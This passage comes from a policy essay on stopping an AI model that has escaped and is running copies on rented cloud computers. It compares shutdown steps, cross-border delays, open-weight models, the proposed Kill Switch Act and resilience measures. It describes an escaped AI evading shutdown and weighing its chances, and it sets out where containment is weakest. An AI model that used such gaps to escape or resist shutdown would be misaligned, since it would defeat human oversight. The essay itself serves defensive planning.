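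| Step | Who can take it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the model | developer | the copies are on other companies' computers |
| Close the rented accounts | cloud companies | they need to know which accounts, and to believe the warning |
| Switch off the machines | data centre operators | a refusal may mean waiting for a court |
| Cut the network connections | internet carriers and exchanges | many firms, untested legal powers |
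| Cut the electricity | utilities, grid operators, governments | backup power, and no authority abroad |

Closing the accounts is by far the best of these options because it is precise, hurts few other people, and is probably allowed under the cloud companies' existing contracts. A government could prepare cheaply by keeping a list of night-time contacts at the main companies and agreeing with them beforehand what evidence would be enough to close an account. This may do more good than a new emergency power, although the government would still have to compel a company that didn't answer. Colgan and colleagues make the related criticism that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

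The list of companies could be long. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

Speed depends on the least cooperative country:

time to contain every copy = time taken by the slowest country

If companies in three countries close the accounts in 4 hours, but a fourth country requires a court order that takes 5 days, containment takes 5 days. A plan based on the average time of 33 hours would fail. Extra staff in Washington would not shorten this delay, but an agreement with the fourth country might save more than four days. Gruetzemacher points out that the alternative to coordination may be violating another state's sovereignty.

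Authorities have shown that they can act together across borders against software running on other people's machines. In January 2021, police from eight countries jointly took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented to one another. But the police had prepared for a long time and chose the day, and Emotet was back before the end of the year. Nobody has done the same against an AI model at a few hours' notice.

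None of the American proposals would require a rehearsal of this case. Officials could run a simple, useful one by putting a harmless program on rented computers in four countries, telling the duty officers that it was an escaped model, and timing how long it took to get every copy removed. The first results would probably be embarrassing, but they would give the governments a time to improve on.

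Judged by the checks for a workable plan, the governments have access to the necessary means but no guaranteed right to use them. In the United States, officials can act against the developer but may lack authority over everyone else, and the slowest response could take days. If a government promised today to stop such a model, it could not reliably keep that promise.

### What open-weight models change

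Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Most of the ladder's first step is impossible with such a model, because the developer can withdraw its own service but cannot recall the copies, and may not know who has them.

Harmful copies of an open-weight model are also harder to detect. If a company has kept its weights private, finding them on a stranger's rented computer is good evidence that something is wrong. But thousands of people may be using the same open-weight model for ordinary work, so responders would have to identify the harmful copies by what they do. Even if they removed every one, somebody could download the model and start again.

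The Kill Switch Act was plainly written for hosted services. A company that only publishes weights doesn't sell access to the model through a service, so the bill as introduced does not appear to cover it. The Secretary would have to consider how a developer distributes its weights when revising the definitions, but a wider definition would not enable the developer to shut down copies that other people have downloaded. For these models, a credible plan has to rely on cloud companies, protecting likely targets, and testing before release.

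Open weights do have one advantage for responders, who can run the model on an isolated computer and study it without waiting for the developer's permission. This might save hours of verification when the developer is slow to respond or abroad.

### Whether the first plan has to come before the means

Supporters of these proposals could fairly object that it is too early to fault the plans for lacking drills and equipment. Officials can't spend money on a response, or require anyone to rehearse it, until someone has given them the job. Alaska's Prince William Sound got a serious response system only after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the Kill Switch Act, credited the act's sponsors with confronting the problem "before a crisis forces the question".

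This is a good defence of a first plan if the planners treat the plan as a list of work to do. The Kill Switch Act has some of the right features, since it would require the Secretary to issue rules within 90 days, publish voluntary standards within 180 days, and revisit the rules every year. The rules would be better if they also required each company to perform a shutdown and report how long it took.

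The defence that a plan is only a first draft becomes weaker as time passes. Alyeska's plan was twelve years old when the tanker hit the reef. Supporters can also promise too much at the start. Steinhauser said the bill would help ensure that people can say stop "no matter how capable these systems become". The bill gives an official the power to tell certain companies to stop. That power is worth having, but it cannot guarantee that every future system will stop.

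### Making recovery possible

Gruetzemacher's defence of planning is more ambitious, because it extends to cases in which regaining control would be impossible today. The remedy, which Gruetzemacher calls resilience, relies on physical and mathematical limits that apply to any system, however intelligent, so that people don't have to outwit it. Engineers could, for example, design an autonomous machine's hardware to require cryptographic authorization before the machine acts.

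Another kind of resilience protects people from harm caused by the response itself. If cities had reserves of food and medicine and some backup power, a shutdown would kill fewer people, and officials would be more willing to order one in time. Gruetzemacher also hopes that strong preparations would deter an AI system that was weighing its chances. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since it assumes the system would calculate much as a cautious government would.

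Gruetzemacher considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI development. It may be easier, because reserves of medicine are also useful in a pandemic or a war, and people can vote for them without believing in rogue AI. But reserves cost money every year and look wasteful until an emergency comes. Britain had more reason to expect a pandemic than any country has to expect an AI catastrophe, and it was still badly prepared.

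Resilience has an advantage over most plans for an AI catastrophe because people can check much of it now. An engineer can throw the switch at one power station and see whether it works. A hospital can count how many days of fuel it has, which a minister would need to know before deciding whether to cut the power.
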